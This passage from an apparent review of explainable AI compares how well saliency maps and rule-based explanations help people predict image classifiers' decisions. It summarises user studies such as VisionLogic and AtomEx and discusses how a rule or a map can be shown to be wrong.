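In the third task, the network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no method helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where to look but not what to look for. If a map colours a fox's ears, people still don't know whether the network relies on the ears' shape, size or colour. In the husky task, people only needed to notice that the map coloured the background.

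This explanation is plausible and fits the data. The maps helped less the more similar the coloured regions of the two classes looked. But the evidence comes from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways, such as the network used and how much people already knew about the subject.

In the same experiment, faithfulness scores, measured by deleting pixels, did not predict which maps were useful. Some of the methods with the best scores helped people least. However, people shown maps that coloured eye-catching parts of the image without using the network did slightly worse on huskies and wolves than people with no maps. A map needs to reflect the network to some degree, but above that level a higher score may not make the map easier to learn from.

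Geng and colleagues used the same procedure with 465 people to test pictures derived from logical conditions. Like NeuroLogic, their system VisionLogic uses thresholds on units as conditions. It picks a few units that are enough to reproduce the network's answer and colours the parts of the photograph that keep each condition true. Participants saw only the coloured photographs, so the study tested pictures rather than rules.

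On huskies and wolves, VisionLogic had a utility of 1.25 and did significantly better than two older concept-based methods and than no explanation. On otters and beavers, its utility was 1.10. It again did significantly better than the older methods, but the researchers report no significant advantage over no explanation, perhaps because people without explanations already got about 90 per cent right. On kit foxes and red foxes, its utility was 0.98, so it did not help. The saliency maps showed a similar pattern, which suggests that basing an explanation on logical conditions is not enough to show viewers what to look for.

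### Recent experiments

Several newer studies do not measure whether people understand the network. In the *MorphoSHAP* (2026) user study, 43 people named the object in a partly hidden photograph and chose the clearest map. This tests whether a map covers the recognisable parts of an object, which the network may not have used. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave enough information and whether they trusted the result. Such ratings may mean little, since people in Chu and colleagues' trial gave random maps 4.7 out of 7.

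The test in *Conversational Explanations* (2025) is more demanding. People saw three classifiers that gave the same answers but had different explanations, and chose the one they expected to be most accurate on new images. The researchers had selected images for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations, so picking the most sensible-looking map was a good strategy. In real life, how sensible a classifier's maps look may not match how accurate it is.

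Another approach is to replace saliency maps with simple sketches of the features that mattered, as Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) did in *SketchXplain*. People interpreted sketches of facial expressions more quickly than saliency maps, and sketches of skin lesions helped people without medical training diagnose the lesions. A sketch can show the shape of an eyebrow as well as its position, so it supplies some of the "what" that Colin and colleagues found missing.

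*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) combines a picture with an explicit rule. The system colours recurring parts of photographs, such as a bus's windows or wheels, and gives points for each part that covers enough of the image. If the total reaches a fixed number, the answer is yes. In one example, where the required total is 5, a school bus earns 14 points and an ambulance earns 2, for its wheels.

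Thirty people studied the scorecards of three networks, with six solved examples for each, and then predicted the networks' answers for 24 new photographs. They were right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 87.5 per cent for applying the scorecards perfectly. Half of the photographs showed things that the scorecard or network might confuse with the target, which made the test harder than everyday use.

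Adding up points is easy, so people probably struggled to decide which parts a new photograph contained and whether they were large enough. ProtoTree's users had a similar problem. People also never learned what kind of object each network detected, so they could not use its name as a guide.

Three of the photographs met the card's requirements although the network rejected them. People answered "yes" to these 70 per cent of the time, agreeing with the card rather than the network. They may have followed the card, or they may have noticed that the photographs looked like the examples. If they followed the card, people can learn the mistakes of a simple rule that imitates a network. The cards agreed with the networks 98.4 per cent of the time on average across 20 classes, but most photographs from outside the class were easy to reject. For beagles, agreement fell to 67 per cent on photographs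 of the five most similar classes.

None of these studies compared a rule with a saliency map for the same network, which is the comparison that matters most here. Tredowicz and colleagues had no group with maps, and Geng and colleagues had no group with rules. The closest evidence is still the comparisons of short rules with LIME's feature weights, which used tables, text and questions about images. The claim that pictures are more intuitive than rules has therefore not been tested directly.

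### Finding a mistake in a rule or a map

A rule is either true or false. If someone claims that the network classes every patient over 60 with cholesterol over 300 as "high risk", one such patient classed as "low risk" proves them wrong. Anyone who can run the network can look for such a patient, and a solver can search every possible input.

A saliency map has no counterexample of this kind. In the small classifier, which has a threshold of 1.5, the input (1, 0.8, 0.2) adds up to 2 and is classed as high, while (0.7, 0.6, 0) adds up to 1.3 and is classed as low. The gradient map colours all three features alike for both inputs. Both maps are correct, but neither includes the threshold, so nobody could work out the class from them. Tredowicz and colleagues make the same objection to heat maps of photographs, which show where the evidence is but not how it adds up to a decision.

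The numbers behind a gradient map can be checked. If the gradient at a pixel is 2, raising the pixel's brightness by 0.01 should raise the score by about 0.02. But the finished picture often omits the information needed for this check. For instance, Chu and colleagues ignored whether each value was positive or negative and rescaled every map. A viewer could see which pixels had the largest values, but not whether they raised or lowered the predicted age, or by how much. To test whether a coloured patch matters, someone needs access to the network and must choose whether to blacken the patch, blur it or replace it with something else. The result may depend on that choice.

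People may learn from saliency maps by turning them into rules. Someone who sees the snowy background highlighted in several photographs of wolves might conclude that the network labels any photograph with snow "wolf". The maps do not prove this rule, because they only concern those photographs, but it is easy to test with a photograph of a husky in the snow. If the network labels that photograph "husky", the rule is wrong, even though every map may have been right.
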